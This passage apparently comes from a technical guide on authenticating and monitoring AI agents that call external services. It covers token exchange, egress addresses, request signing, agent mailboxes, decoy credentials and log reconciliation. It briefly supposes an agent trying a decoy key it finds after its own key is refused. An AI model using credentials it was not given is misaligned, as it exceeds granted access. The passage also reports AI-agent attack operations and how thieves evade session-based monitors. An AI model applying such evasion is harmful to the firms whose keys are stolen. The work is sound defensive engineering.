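Short token lifetimes give less protection when an agent can exchange a token for one that expires later. Suppose the support agent's first token runs from 10:15 to 10:20, and the firm withdraws j.lind's access at 10:16. If the authorisation server doesn't check for revocation, an exchange at 10:19 produces a token that lasts until 10:24, and another at 10:23 produces one that lasts until 10:28. The last agent in the chain can then use her permissions for twelve minutes after she lost them. If the server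 never issued a token that expired later than the one exchanged for it, the whole chain would have stopped at 10:20.

South calls revocation in such chains "largely unsolved", and considers the problem worst for tokens that agents can restrict and pass on without contacting the issuer. He points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that organisations use to notify one another of security events in nearly real time. Another option is to limit the number of operations. An agent that reads ten records a second can read 3,000 before a five-minute token expires, but a limit of 20 reads would stop it after two seconds, even if nobody had noticed a problem.

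Revocation can also cut off too much. The research agent may be working for two people at once:

```
j.lind   -> support-agent -> research-agent
l.moreau -> research-agent
```

Disabling the research agent when j.lind's access ends would also stop the report that the analyst, l.moreau, is waiting for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that treats these permissions as a graph and revokes individual links. An agent shared by several parties remains available as long as at least one independent path to it is valid. The research agent could therefore keep working for l.moreau after the firm cut the link from j.lind. The firm would still have to cancel any tokens that carry j.lind's name, or the agent could keep using her permissions.

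The survey also warns that an agent further down the chain may continue after the first agent has changed its plan, and that a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. Revoking a token doesn't remove the message from the queue, so the program that sends it has to check the permission again just before sending.

### Proposals for agents that act for users

South, writing for the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, wants agents to use delegation instead of impersonation, with access tokens that identify both the user and the agent. In his view, existing OAuth methods work well when the user is present and one organisation controls both the agent and its tools. They may not be enough when an agent works across organisations, runs for hours after the user has left, or acts for several people with different permissions.

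It is also hard to get a person's meaningful consent for everything an agent does. In South's example, an analyst tells an agent to rearrange an advertising budget, which could lead to hundreds of calls within seconds. Nobody can review that many requests, and people asked to approve too many start to approve them without reading. South suggests that users or administrators set limits in advance, and that the system ask for approval on a separate device only when a request is unusual or risky.

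Ordinary token exchange takes place between servers, so j.lind may never see a screen asking whether the support agent may act for her. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes asking for her consent. The request would name the agent in a field called `requested_actor`, and the agent would have to prove its identity before it received a token. WorkOS considers this kind of consent the main missing piece. Microsoft's Entra software already issues tokens that identify an agent acting for a user, but its method is specific to Microsoft.

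The proposal has stalled, at least in its original form. It was an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Its last revision was in August 2025, and it expired the following February. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), a different proposal, has also expired.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the draft with the best standing. Employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta helped write it. It explains how to combine existing protocols and defines no new one. When an agent acts for a user, the draft requires systems to keep the user's identity for access decisions and audit records. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. That version is official work in progress and can still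 change a good deal before it becomes a standard.

Several individual drafts from 2026 address parts of the same problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one consistent way to name the actor in different kinds of token. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* combines existing OAuth extensions and includes evidence of the user's consent. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) needs no new token fields or server addresses, which suggests that the basic parts already exist and that the main thing missing is agreement on how to use them. A firm can adopt token exchange now with the services that support it, but it can't count on two suppliers implementing it the same way.

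### When the service accepts only the person

Many services can't use a token with two names. Suppose the customer database accepts only a token that j.lind obtains by logging in. The broker can store her token and attach it to the agent's calls, provided it first checks a token that names both her and the agent. South describes a gateway that translates in this way for older services, and Kasselman and colleagues allow agents to exchange their own credentials for ones that such a service understands. The two logs then differ:

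```
database: 10:15:02 record.read id=31882 account=j.lind ip=203.0.113.20 result=ok
broker:   10:15:02 record.read id=31882 user=j.lind agent=support-agent task=case-5520 result=ok
```

Only the firm's own broker log still shows that the agent made the call. The database company can't verify this or block the agent without also blocking j.lind. The broker also has to enforce the intersection rule, because the database would allow writes and exports with j.lind's token. If the agent bypasses the broker with that token, it has all of her permissions, and there is no record that the agent made the calls.

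The firm could instead give the support agent its own database account. The database would then log requests under the agent's name and could limit the agent to reading, but the requests wouldn't identify j.lind. The account would need access to the records of every customer any employee might ask about, and the broker would have to determine which of those records j.lind may see. If a service accepts only one name, the firm has to leave out either the agent's or the employee's. The agent's own account is probably the better choice where all employees have similar access, and j.lind's token is probably better where their access differs greatly.

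The worst case is an agent that clicks and types like a person in a browser where the user has already logged in. South considers it nearly impossible to distinguish such an agent's actions from the user's. A broker designed for API calls doesn't help, so the firm would need to run the agent's browser on a separate machine and record its actions there. Web Bot Auth could eventually let the website identify which company's agent software is calling, but it doesn't establish that j.lind delegated the task.

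Some impersonation may still be acceptable. Jones and colleagues permit it, and the issuer can give the token a narrow scope and a short lifetime. Impersonation works with existing services and automatically applies the person's permissions. People also use mail programs that send messages in their name, and nobody insists that recipients log which program was used. South acknowledges that identifying agents everywhere reduces privacy, because the same records that help an auditor could let others follow a user's activity across services.

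When j.lind clicks "send", a mail program does what she told it to do. South points out that an agent has to interpret loosely worded instructions, so its choices may not be hers, and the log should show the difference. Restricting the token limits the damage the agent can do but doesn't identify who did it. If j.lind denies exporting 3,000 records, the fact that the token was valid for only five minutes doesn't show whether she or the agent exported them.

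The support agent could reasonably use j.lind's token to read single records while she waits for the answer, as long as the broker logs each call. The broker should refuse any write or export request that uses that token, since someone is most likely to dispute those actions later.

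## What does it add to give an agent its own network and email addresses?

Some external services that accept only a plain API key can restrict the key to a source IP address, so a thief would also have to call from that address. This helps only if few other programs can call from the same address, and in an ordinary cloud setup a great many can.

### How calls leave a cloud platform

A server in the cloud usually has a private address, such as 10.0.2.15, that machines on the internet can't reach. When the server calls the payment service, a gateway replaces the private address with a public one and records which machine opened the connection, so that it can pass the reply back. This is called network address translation (NAT). It lets hundreds of machines share one public address, so all their requests appear to the payment service to come from 203.0.113.20.

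Some platforms run a customer's program on demand without giving the customer a server. Calls from these platforms often leave through a pool of addresses that the provider uses for many customers and may change without notice. A payment service that trusted the pool would also trust calls from the provider's other customers.

A dedicated egress address is one the firm reserves for a single agent or a chosen group of agents. With NAT, the firm puts the machines that send the invoice agent's calls in their own subnet, a section of its private network. The firm then routes everything leaving that subnet through a gateway with the reserved address, say 203.0.113.31. The gateway distinguishes traffic only by where it comes from inside the network, so it can't separate two agents on one server.

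A forward proxy can. This is a program that opens outbound connections for other programs, and it can choose the public address according to who is asking:

1. The credential broker connects to the proxy with the invoice agent's certificate and asks for a connection to `api.payments.example`.
2. The proxy checks that the invoice agent may contact that destination.
3. The proxy opens the connection from 203.0.113.31.
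4. The broker sets up encryption with the payment service through this connection, so the proxy carries the request but can't read it.

With either method, the firewall has to block every other way out to the internet and stop other programs from using the reserved one. The firm should also keep the address for as long as any service trusts it, because cloud providers reassign released addresses and the service would then trust the next customer to get it.

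A separate address also keeps one agent's bad behaviour from affecting the others. If the research agent requests pages too fast and a website's security provider blocks 203.0.113.20, every program behind that address loses access to the sites the provider protects.

### Checking the key and the address together

Suppose the firm tells the payment service to accept the invoice agent's key only from 203.0.113.31. Somebody then copies the key and tries it from another computer:

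```
14:02:40 payout.create 1900.00 account=invoice-agent key=..T3WD ip=203.0.113.31 result=ok
14:31:18 payout.create 4800.00 account=invoice-agent key=..T3WD ip=198.51.100.7 result=ip_not_allowed
```

The restriction stops the payment, and the firm can infer from the refused call that someone else probably has the key. If the service records addresses but can't restrict them, the firm can still set an alert for calls from any other address, although the money may be gone by the time the alert arrives.

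| Key | Address | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The agent is working normally, or an intruder is on its machine | Look for other signs |
| Right | Wrong | Someone has copied the key, or the firm has moved the agent | Replace the key unless a planned move explains the call |
| Wrong | Right | The broker is using an old key, or a program inside the firm is trying keys it has found | Find the program that sent the call |
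| Wrong | Wrong | A stranger is guessing | Usually none |

The most useful alert is for a request that uses the invoice agent's key from a network address that isn't the agent's. This should almost never happen by accident, because the agent's address changes only when the firm changes it, whereas an employee's changes as they move between home, the office and a train.

A request that uses the support agent's key but comes from the invoice agent's address deserves attention, because an intruder in the invoice agent's environment may have found the key. The payment service can report the mismatch to the firm because it knows whose key it is. If a key is invalid, the service may not know which customer to tell, so the firm has to look for the refusal in its broker's log.

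### Did address restrictions stop the Drift thieves?

Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that attempts to enter the company's Salesforce system with a stolen Drift token failed because the connection came from an address that Okta hadn't authorised. Okta calls its restriction on addresses the most important control in preventing a breach. Its chief security officer, David Bradbury, described a "short burst of attempts" to CyberScoop.

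Nobody outside Okta seems to have confirmed this publicly. But the control Okta credits is a Salesforce feature, so Okta had little commercial reason to exaggerate its importance. Okta also compared the attempts with the signs of the attack that Google's researchers had published, and they matched.

However, Okta found the attempts only when it searched its logs after learning of the theft. The restriction kept the thief out, but it doesn't seem to have raised an alarm that anyone acted on. An early alarm at one customer could have warned Salesloft and the other customers. Okta doesn't date the attempts, so it is unclear how much time an early alarm would have saved.

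Okta was also a customer of Gainsight, another company whose stolen tokens gave intruders access to Salesforce systems from late October 2025. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls with protecting the company again. This is weaker evidence, because Okta doesn't describe any blocked attempt to use a Gainsight token against it.

Drift and Gainsight had both declared their address ranges before the attacks, and Salesforce could limit access to connections from those ranges, so other customers could have set the same rule. Okta says the Drift theft affected more than 700 organisations. CyberScoop explains that many companies don't set such rules because the work is manual and often laborious, and every supplier in the chain has to help. Okta would like to restrict addresses on all its outside software but finds that many suppliers don't offer the option.

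The rule worked partly because the thief called from outside Drift's cloud environment. Calls from inside it might well have come from one of Drift's declared addresses, and Okta's restriction would then have allowed them.

### An attacker who calls from the right address

Attackers do work from inside their victims' clouds. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) includes a case that Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of that year. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a group of AI agents there. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run the operation in less than six hours. The operation compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

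The agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed technical problems and switched between IP addresses without human help. Because they operated from the victim's cloud, their traffic came from legitimate addresses.

An attacker can get around a block list of known bad addresses by switching to a new one. A list of permitted addresses prevents this unless the attacker can send from one of them, which an intruder in the victim's cloud may be able to do. The published accounts don't mention whether any of the targeted services restricted addresses, so the case shows that attackers can get into a victim's cloud but not how often that lets them get past a list of permitted addresses.

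ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes two more cases from Google's research in which attackers used hijacked cloud environments, in one case to host a language model and in the other to run AI workloads at the victim's expense. The attackers seem to have wanted computing power more than a trusted address, but the hijacked environments would have given them both.

A dedicated address still limits this kind of intruder. If the payment key works only from 203.0.113.31, someone who breaks in elsewhere at the firm can't use it without also reaching the invoice agent's subnet or proxy, or getting permission to change the firm's network settings. Those settings therefore need as much protection as the keys.

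The same Google report describes an attacker's server that organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Checking a key generally means making a call with it. If the key worked only from one network address, the service would refuse the attacker's call, and the owner would have a warning if the service reported the refusal.

Automatic refusal is more valuable when attacks are fast, since six hours may pass before anyone reads an alert. In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, but by November its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as "shifting to autonomous attacks".

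### How many addresses does the firm need?

Suppose a reserved address and its gateway cost 40 a month. One for each of the three agent types would cost 120 a month, and one for each of the 60 running copies would cost 2,400. A proxy with several addresses would be cheaper, but the firm would still have to register each address at each service, which means 9 entries for the three types or 180 for the copies. Copies may also start and stop many times a day, faster than anyone could update a payment company's settings.

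A group of agents can share one address if the firm would gain little by stopping one member from using another's key. The 20 copies of the invoice agent are such a group, because they have the same permissions and probably run on the same servers.

The support and research agents are a less obvious case. If they share an address, an intruder in the research agent's environment who finds the support agent's key can use it to issue refunds. A small firm might accept that risk if refunds have a low limit. It could then group agents by what an intruder could do with their keys, rather than by how similar the agents are, and use three addresses: one for the invoice agent, one for the support and research agents, and one for test scripts and everything else.

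The firm should register a spare address in advance for any agent whose work can't wait. Otherwise, a failed gateway stops supplier payments until the payment company approves a new address.

If the invoice agent uses an MCP server that another company hosts, its calls don't pass through the firm's gateway. The firm would have to ask that company for a dedicated address or run the MCP server itself.

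### Signing each request

NIST has warned that static API keys and long-lived bearer tokens don't prove the identity of whoever presents them, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. A cryptographic signature is better proof, and it doesn't depend on where the agent runs.

*HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), an internet standard from 2024, defines how to sign chosen parts of a web request. For a supplier payment, the broker would assemble a text like this and sign it with the invoice agent's private key:

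```
"@method": POST
"@authority": api.payments.example
"@path": /payouts
"content-digest": sha-256=:X48E...=:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1793628160;expires=1793628220;keyid="inv-2026-11"
```

The first three lines give the type of request, the service and the operation. The content digest is a fingerprint of the request's body, which contains the amount and the supplier's account number. The last line lists the signed parts, the signature's creation time, its expiry time one minute later, and the name of the key.

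The payment service builds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature with the agent's public key. It also calculates the body's digest, which won't match the signed one if someone has changed 1,900.00 to 4,900.00. DPoP alone would not detect that change because it doesn't sign the body. The service should still reject a signature it has already seen.

The standard does not specify how the service gets the public key. The payment company could ask for it when the firm opens the account. A website that the research agent visits for the first time has no account to look up. Web Bot Auth, which uses these signatures to identify automated visitors, is meant for this case. The IETF formed a working group for it in 2025.

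Under Web Bot Auth, the firm publishes its agents' public keys in a file on its website, at the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. The agent signs each request and can include a header with the address of the firm's website. The visited site downloads the file, finds the key named in the signature and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with one of the firm's private keys. If the firm publishes a separate key for each agent, the site can also tell the agents apart.

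The minimum signature under Web Bot Auth covers much less than the one in the payment example. It may cover only the name of the visited site, the key's name, and the signature's creation and expiry times, so someone who captured it could reuse it for other pages on that site until it expired. That risk is small when an agent reads public pages, but a payment needs the fuller signature.

The table compares a plain key tied to an address with a signed request. It assumes that the thief has the API key but can't copy the private signing key:

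| Where the thief is | Key tied to an address | Signed request |
|---|---|---|
| On an outside computer | Fails | Fails |
| On another machine behind the same address | Works | Fails |
| In control of the broker's machine | Works | Works |

Support for signing agents' requests has come mainly from companies that run agents for the open web and companies that protect websites. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Amazon added signing to the browser it offers for agents later that year. Cloudflare and Akamai, which filter traffic for many websites, can check the signatures. The firm can't assume that its payment service or customer database will check them, and an unchecked signature has no effect.

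### Who decides which agents get in?

A valid signature identifies a visitor, but the site still has to decide whether to let it in. A large news site might keep its own list of accepted agents, while the owner of a small shop is more likely to leave the decision to the company that filters the shop's traffic.

That could give a few companies a lot of power. Cloudflare says that about a fifth of all websites use its network, and it keeps its own list of recognised agents. If Cloudflare left the research agent off that list, or if many sites began refusing unlisted agents by default, the agent could lose access to much of the web without any site owner having considered it. This would hurt a new company more than OpenAI, because few sites would want to risk blocking OpenAI's agent by accident. An intermediary that also sells services to agent developers, as Cloudflare does, would also have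 a reason to favour some developers over others.

On the other hand, anyone can publish a key, and any website can use it to check signatures without an intermediary. Filtering companies already decide which automated visitors to block, partly by guessing from their addresses and behaviour. A small firm without a well-known address range may find it easier to prove its identity with a signature than to rely on these companies guessing correctly.

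The lists built on the signatures are therefore more dangerous than the signatures themselves. It would help to publish the criteria, provide a way to appeal, and let site owners override the default. The firm loses little by signing the research agent's requests, except that websites can then recognise the agent on every visit and may work out what the firm is researching.

### A mailbox of its own

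The invoice agent receives bills by email. Connecting it to an accounts payable employee's mailbox is quick, but permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox. The agent could read years of correspondence, perhaps including contracts and messages about colleagues' pay. A thief with the agent's token could read the same mail, as happened to a few companies through Drift's mail connection.

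Access to the mailbox can also give access to other accounts. Many services email a link to reset a forgotten password. Anyone who can read the employee's mail can request such a link, set a new password and log in as the employee, unless the service asks for further proof. The mail token, though issued only for reading bills, can then be used to impersonate the employee on other systems.

An agent with its own mailbox, `invoice-agent@firm.example`, sees only what people send to that address. If it receives 60 bills a day and the firm moves messages after 30 days to an archive the agent can't open, a thief with the agent's access finds at most about 1,800 messages. The firm shouldn't use the address to register accounts at other services, because those services would send password reset links there.

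Giving an agent its own mailbox doesn't stop it from reading others. In Microsoft 365, an application with permission to read mail without a signed-in user can by default read every mailbox in the organisation, so an administrator has to restrict the invoice agent to its own. The firm can test the restriction by using the agent's credential to request a message from someone else's mailbox. The mail service should refuse the request.

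The firm's mail server also has to stop the invoice agent from sending mail with an employee's address in the "From" line. The usual safeguards against forged mail don't prevent this, because they let a recipient verify that a message came from `firm.example` but not which of the firm's accounts sent it. The agent could still sign the employee's name in the text, so the firm should add a fixed signature that identifies the agent.

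Sometimes the support agent does need to write for j.lind, for example to a customer who knows her. Email has had a way to show this since long before AI agents. The message format allows one address for the author and another for whoever actually sent the message, and its standard gives the example of a secretary who sends mail for someone else:

```
From:   j.lind@firm.example
Sender: support-agent@firm.example
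```

Sending email on behalf of an employee is delegation, because both names reach the recipient's mail system. Some mail programs display the sender as "support-agent on behalf of j.lind", while others show only j.lind. For a message that promises a refund or changes a supplier's bank details, the agent should write from its own address and copy in the employee.

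## What does monitoring of outbound calls look for?

Address restrictions, narrow permissions and short-lived tokens block some of a thief's calls, but others will meet every condition, and the firm can find those only in its records. It can check whether a call fits the identity's baseline, the record of that identity's normal activity, and whether its own systems sent the call at all.

### Four records of one payment

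When the invoice agent pays a bill, up to four systems record something about it (the values are invented):

```
broker:  14:02:40 payout.create 1900.00 agent=invoice-agent task=bill-7731 req=a41f token=..9FE2 result=ok
service: 14:02:40 payout.create 1900.00 account=invoice-agent req=a41f token=..9FE2 ip=203.0.113.31 result=ok
flow:    14:02:39 from=10.0.2.15 to=192.0.2.80:443 sent=2310 received=1120
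bill:    2 November, invoice-agent, 61 payouts, fees 18.30
```

Only the broker's log records the task. Calls that somebody else made with the agent's credential appear only in the service's log. The flow record, from the firm's network equipment, gives the two machines and the number of bytes, but not the content, which is encrypted. The bill gives only totals, though it may be the only record that a small supplier provides.

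The request ID, `a41f`, is the best field for joining the records. The broker generates it and sends it with the call, and the service stores it. If the service doesn't store it, the time, operation, amount and last characters of the token will usually identify the call. A flow record can be matched only by time and address, and a bill only by account and day. GovTech Singapore recommends collecting all agents' logs in one system, with the same agent, session and request IDs throughout. Otherwise, someone investigating an incident has to work out whether `inv-07` and `invoice/7` are the same program.

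Searching by identity is essential because the logs are so large. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating cloud break-ins, describes logs with thousands of records an hour, almost all of them harmless and almost all tied to valid identities. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate attacks, includes a tool that searches cloud logs by identity, operation, source address, response status and time.

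AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* explains that when a program looks up a website's address through AWS's own resolver, the lookup doesn't pass through the network firewall. An intruder can hide stolen data in the names being looked up, so the firm needs to log lookups as well as network traffic.

### Eight signals and their innocent causes

| Signal | Impersonation it can reveal | Innocent cause |
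|---|---|---|
| New source address or client software | A stolen key used from elsewhere, or another program using a trusted address | The firm moved the agent or updated a library |
| An operation the identity has never used | Another agent using a shared key or one it found | A new version of the agent |
| A jump in volume, rate or cost | A stolen key, especially at a model provider | Month-end work, or an agent repeating failed calls |
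| Refused or rate-limited calls | A thief testing a key, or a token tried at the wrong service | An expired token or a removed permission |
| Unusual hours | A stolen key, or an agent in a person's session | A backlog after an outage |
| Use from two places at once | A copied key, or a token that an MCP server forwards | Two copies of the agent, or a switch to a spare gateway |
| Bulk reads | A stolen key, or an agent in a person's session | A backup or an annual report |
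| Any use of a decoy credential | Keys taken from data or settings files | The firm's own scanner for leaked secrets |

The name of the client software is weak evidence by itself, since the Drift thief used the default names of common Python libraries. A change in the name is more informative. If the invoice agent has sent `python-requests` for six months and calls using its key suddenly send `aiohttp`, someone should find out whether an engineer changed the program.

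A firm can judge a new operation more easily when it comes from an agent than when it comes from an employee. The invoice agent needs one operation at the payment service and one at the database, and the firm's register lists both, so the firm doesn't have to learn them from past behaviour. Microsoft's Entra software, which can monitor agents' logins, instead learns a baseline for each agent and flags access to unfamiliar resources. It also flags spikes in logins and failed attempts to reach resources that the agent isn't authorised to use. Those failed attempts may mean that somebody is misusing the agent's token.

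Cost can be a very strong signal. A small company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on AI services until someone misused its Google Cloud key and ran up $82,314 in roughly two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). If the thief spent at a steady $1,715 an hour, an alert set at $60, ten times the company's normal daily spending, would have gone off after about two minutes, provided the billing data were that fresh. An agent can also run up usage on its own. Kaithapuram (2026) warns developers in *Your Agent Is an API Client. Defend It Like One* that agents sometimes overload services and repeat requests with valid credentials.

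Refused calls are useful only if the firm counts them by reason. METR's staff had learned to ignore rate-limit errors, so they missed three weeks of theft. Ten `expired` responses in an hour probably mean a faulty broker, but a single `insufficient_scope` from an agent that has never had one is worth investigating.

The time of day matters less for agents than for people. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) presents a risk score for office workers' cloud accounts that gives unusual login times the second-highest weight, after the reputation of the source address. A support agent that answers customers all night has no unusual hours, but 3,000 exports at 03:00 under the analyst l.moreau's name would still be odd.

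If each running copy of an agent has its own token, simultaneous use of that token from two places is a strong warning sign, because one copy can't be in two places. If all 20 copies of the invoice agent share a key, their calls will overlap all day, and the firm can only check that they all come from the registered addresses.

Detecting bulk reads requires a precise baseline. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated attacks on a large company's network and found that thefts of whole database tables escaped every detector that kept false alarms to a manageable number. He then added a baseline for the number of rows each identity normally reads from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar one for copying between sites. With these, his main system found 29 of the 39 thefts with no extra false alarms. A baseline that ignored the hour kept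 raising alarms about nightly backups. Canale designed this fix after seeing which attacks he had missed, so it might do less well against other kinds of theft.

### Credentials that nobody should use

A decoy credential is a key that no program or employee has any reason to use. The firm might open an account called `invoice-backup` at the payment service, with no money and no permissions, and leave its key in an old customer note. If somebody finds the key and tries it, the service records this:

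```
03:12:44 balance.read account=invoice-backup key=..V6RJ ip=198.51.100.7 result=insufficient_scope
```

An alert on calls to a decoy doesn't depend on a baseline, so it still works when the agents' normal behaviour changes. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* describes such a signal as suspicious by construction, because "no legitimate workflow has a reason to reach the decoy".

The decoy key should be genuine, so that the payment service knows whom to notify. The firm should also use a different decoy key in each place, so that the key in the alert shows where the leak occurred.

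Suppose a settings file holds three working keys and one decoy. A thief who tests all four will certainly set off the alert. One who tries them in random order and stops at the first that works has a 25% chance of setting it off, because the decoy would have to come first. Decoys work best against automated bulk checking of the kind Google's researchers found, and don't help against thieves who already have the one token they want.

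An agent might also find the decoy in the note and try it after a service refuses the agent's own key. No outsider is involved in that case, but it is still worth an alert because it shows that the agent will use credentials it comes across.

### Why a theft stands out on a separate key

Suppose a larger firm has fifty agents that work independently and call the same model provider. Each averages about 200 calls an hour with a standard deviation of 20, so an agent makes between 180 and 220 calls in roughly two hours out of three. A thief copies one agent's key and adds 300 calls an hour.

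If every agent has its own key, the increase on the stolen key is 300 / 20 = 15 standard deviations, which is too large to mistake for a busy hour.

If all fifty share a key, the firm sees only the total, which is normally 10,000 calls an hour. The variances of independent agents add up, so the total has a standard deviation of 20 × √50, or about 141. The same 300 extra calls now raise the total by only 3%, or about 2.1 standard deviations (300 / 141). If the counts follow a normal curve, an alarm set at this level would go off by chance about once every 60 hours.

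With an alarm at five standard deviations, the firm would notice a thief who added more than 100 calls an hour to a separate key. On the shared key, the thief could add about 700 an hour before the alarm went off. Fifty keys give fifty times as many chances of a false alarm as one key, but if hourly traffic followed a normal distribution, all fifty together would produce only about one false alarm every eight years. Real traffic has more extreme hours than a normal distribution predicts, so false alarms would be more frequent.

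Agents' call volumes are rarely quite independent, because a sale or a Monday morning makes all the agents busy at once. If the correlation between any two agents is 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises to 20 × √(50 × (1 + 49 × 0.1)), or about 344. The thief's 300 calls are then less than one standard deviation of the total, but still 15 standard deviations on the separate key.

Someone using a stolen key can avoid triggering an hourly alarm by spreading out the calls. Twenty extra calls an hour on one key are only one standard deviation above normal. Over 24 hours, they add up to 480 extra calls, which is 4.9 standard deviations because the standard deviation of the daily total is only 20 × √24, or about 98. The firm should therefore check daily totals as well as hourly ones.

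The advantage disappears if the thief has all fifty keys and spreads the calls evenly. Each key then gets only six extra calls an hour, or 0.3 standard deviations, so the theft is easier to detect in the total. A firm with separate keys can still calculate that total by adding up the counts for each key, while a firm with a shared key has only the total.

### Most alerts are false

Suppose the firm's agents make 1,000,000 calls a day and 100 of them are a thief's. A detector catches 99% of the thief's calls and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

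- Real alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share that are real: 99 / 1,099 ≈ 9%

Although the detector is very good, ten of every eleven alerts are false because harmless calls outnumber the thief's by 10,000 to one. At two minutes per alert, one person would need over 36 hours to review a day's alerts.

Grouping the alerts by identity and session makes them manageable to review. Suppose the day's calls are split into 10,000 sessions of 100 calls each, and the thief's calls are all in one session. If false alerts fall at random, a harmless session averages 0.1 of them, and only one or two harmless sessions a day will have three or more. The thief's session will have about 99. An analyst who opens only sessions with at least three alerts will therefore review two or three a day, including the thief's.

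False alerts often come in clusters. If a new version of an agent makes every call in a session look strange, the 1,000 false alerts might come from just ten sessions. The analyst then has eleven sessions to review, one of them real. The real share is still 9%, but this is much less work than reviewing 1,099 separate alerts.

Some published detection rules already work this way. One on detection.fyi, a collection of such rules, alerts only when Microsoft's system has raised more than two warnings about the same user within a short time.

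Canale's system combines different signals about the same identity into one risk score. A signal with weight *w*, between 0 and 1, changes the risk from *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Suppose a new address has a weight of 0.5 and a new operation 0.4. The address raises the risk from 0 to 0.5, and the operation raises it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, the level at which the system can raise an alert. The risk halves every six hours. If the operation came six hours after the address, the risk would have fallen to 0.25, and the operation would raise it to only 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55.

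Canale also gives less weight to frequent signals. A rule that fires 90 times a day keeps a tenth of its original score. In his simulation, this stronger discount cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, and the system still found the same share of attacks.

Linking identities also helped the system find more of the attacks that crossed several systems. It found 81% of them, up from 62%, when it passed some of the risk from one identity to others involved in the same events, with at most ten false alarms a day in both cases. A stolen key found in one company's database and used at another company is an example of such an attack, although Canale's simulated systems all belonged to one company. He also found that the method depends on good records of who owns what, as false alarms rose by 64% without the list of devices.

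A thief can evade monitoring that groups alerts by session by making only one or two calls in each session. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) includes a test case in which an attacker spreads the theft of credentials across five of 25 sessions with an agent. A program that examined the complete log could piece the attack together. The firm should therefore also group alerts by identity over days or weeks, which is possible only if the agent has its own identity.

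### Finding calls that the broker never sent

Log reconciliation avoids the question of what is normal. The firm takes S, the set of calls that the payment service recorded for the invoice agent, and B, the set of calls that the broker sent for it. The difference S \ B contains every call in S that isn't in B:

```
service: 14:02:40 payout.create 1900.00 req=a41f ip=203.0.113.31 result=ok
service: 14:31:18 payout.create 4800.00 req=none ip=203.0.113.31 result=ok
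broker:  14:02:40 payout.create 1900.00 req=a41f result=ok

S \ B:   14:31:18 payout.create 4800.00
```

The 4,800.00 payment came from the agent's registered address during working hours and was below the agent's 5,000.00 limit. An intruder on another machine behind the same gateway might have made it with a copied key. Every other signal could miss this payment, but it appears in the difference because the broker didn't send it.

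The method also works from the first day, before there is any baseline, and imitating the agent's usual behaviour doesn't help a thief evade it. The firm should match request IDs one for one, because comparing them as sets would miss a thief's call that reused `a41f`. The comparison will also flag a few innocent calls, such as when an engineer tests the key by hand or the payment company retries a transfer itself.

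The opposite difference, B \ S, contains calls that the broker sent but the service didn't record. Usually the cause is a failed connection or a late service log. If these calls keep appearing, some of the service's log may be missing, and the firm shouldn't rely on the comparison until it knows why.

Reconciliation fails in several situations:

- **The service has no log for each key.** The firm can still compare all its brokers' calls with all the service's calls, but any script or employee that bypasses the brokers will fill the difference with harmless entries. If the service provides only daily totals, the firm can learn that there was one payment too many but not which one.
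- **The log arrives late.** If the service publishes its log once an hour, a thief has up to an hour before the comparison can even start, far longer than the main export at Cloudflare took.
- **The thief works through the broker.** The call is then in both sets and the difference is empty. The firm has to compare the broker's log with its own business records, and look for a payout without a matching bill.
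- **The intruder can edit the broker's log.** Adding a false entry would hide the call, so the broker should send a copy of each entry to a system that it can't change.

The two logs may also belong to different companies. In the Drift case, each customer could get Salesforce's record of the calls, but only Salesloft could have known which calls Drift had really sent. Salesloft and its customers would have had to share their records to find the thief by comparing the logs.

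Reconciliation is the first check a firm with a broker should set up for payments, because there are few calls and each one ought to have an explanation. There seem to be no published figures, though, on how often it catches a theft.

### What the detection studies measured

None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed here measures the impersonation of an AI agent at an external service. Pandey and colleagues come close by testing stolen cloud keys, but the keys belong to simulated employees. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests whether a detector notices when a different person takes over an agent's session. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) covers the detection of tool calls and responses that an attacker has altered.

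| Study | Data | What the detector had to find | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | 8,500 synthetic AWS records | A thief using a stolen key | 92.0% | 6.7% |
| Pandey and colleagues | The same | A thief imitating the key's owner | 83.9% | 6.7% |
| Canale | Ten simulated runs of a company network | Attacks of 26 types | 71% | At most 10 a day |
| Shavit | Sessions assembled from logged agent runs | Another person taking over | 24.2% of their calls | 5% of calls |
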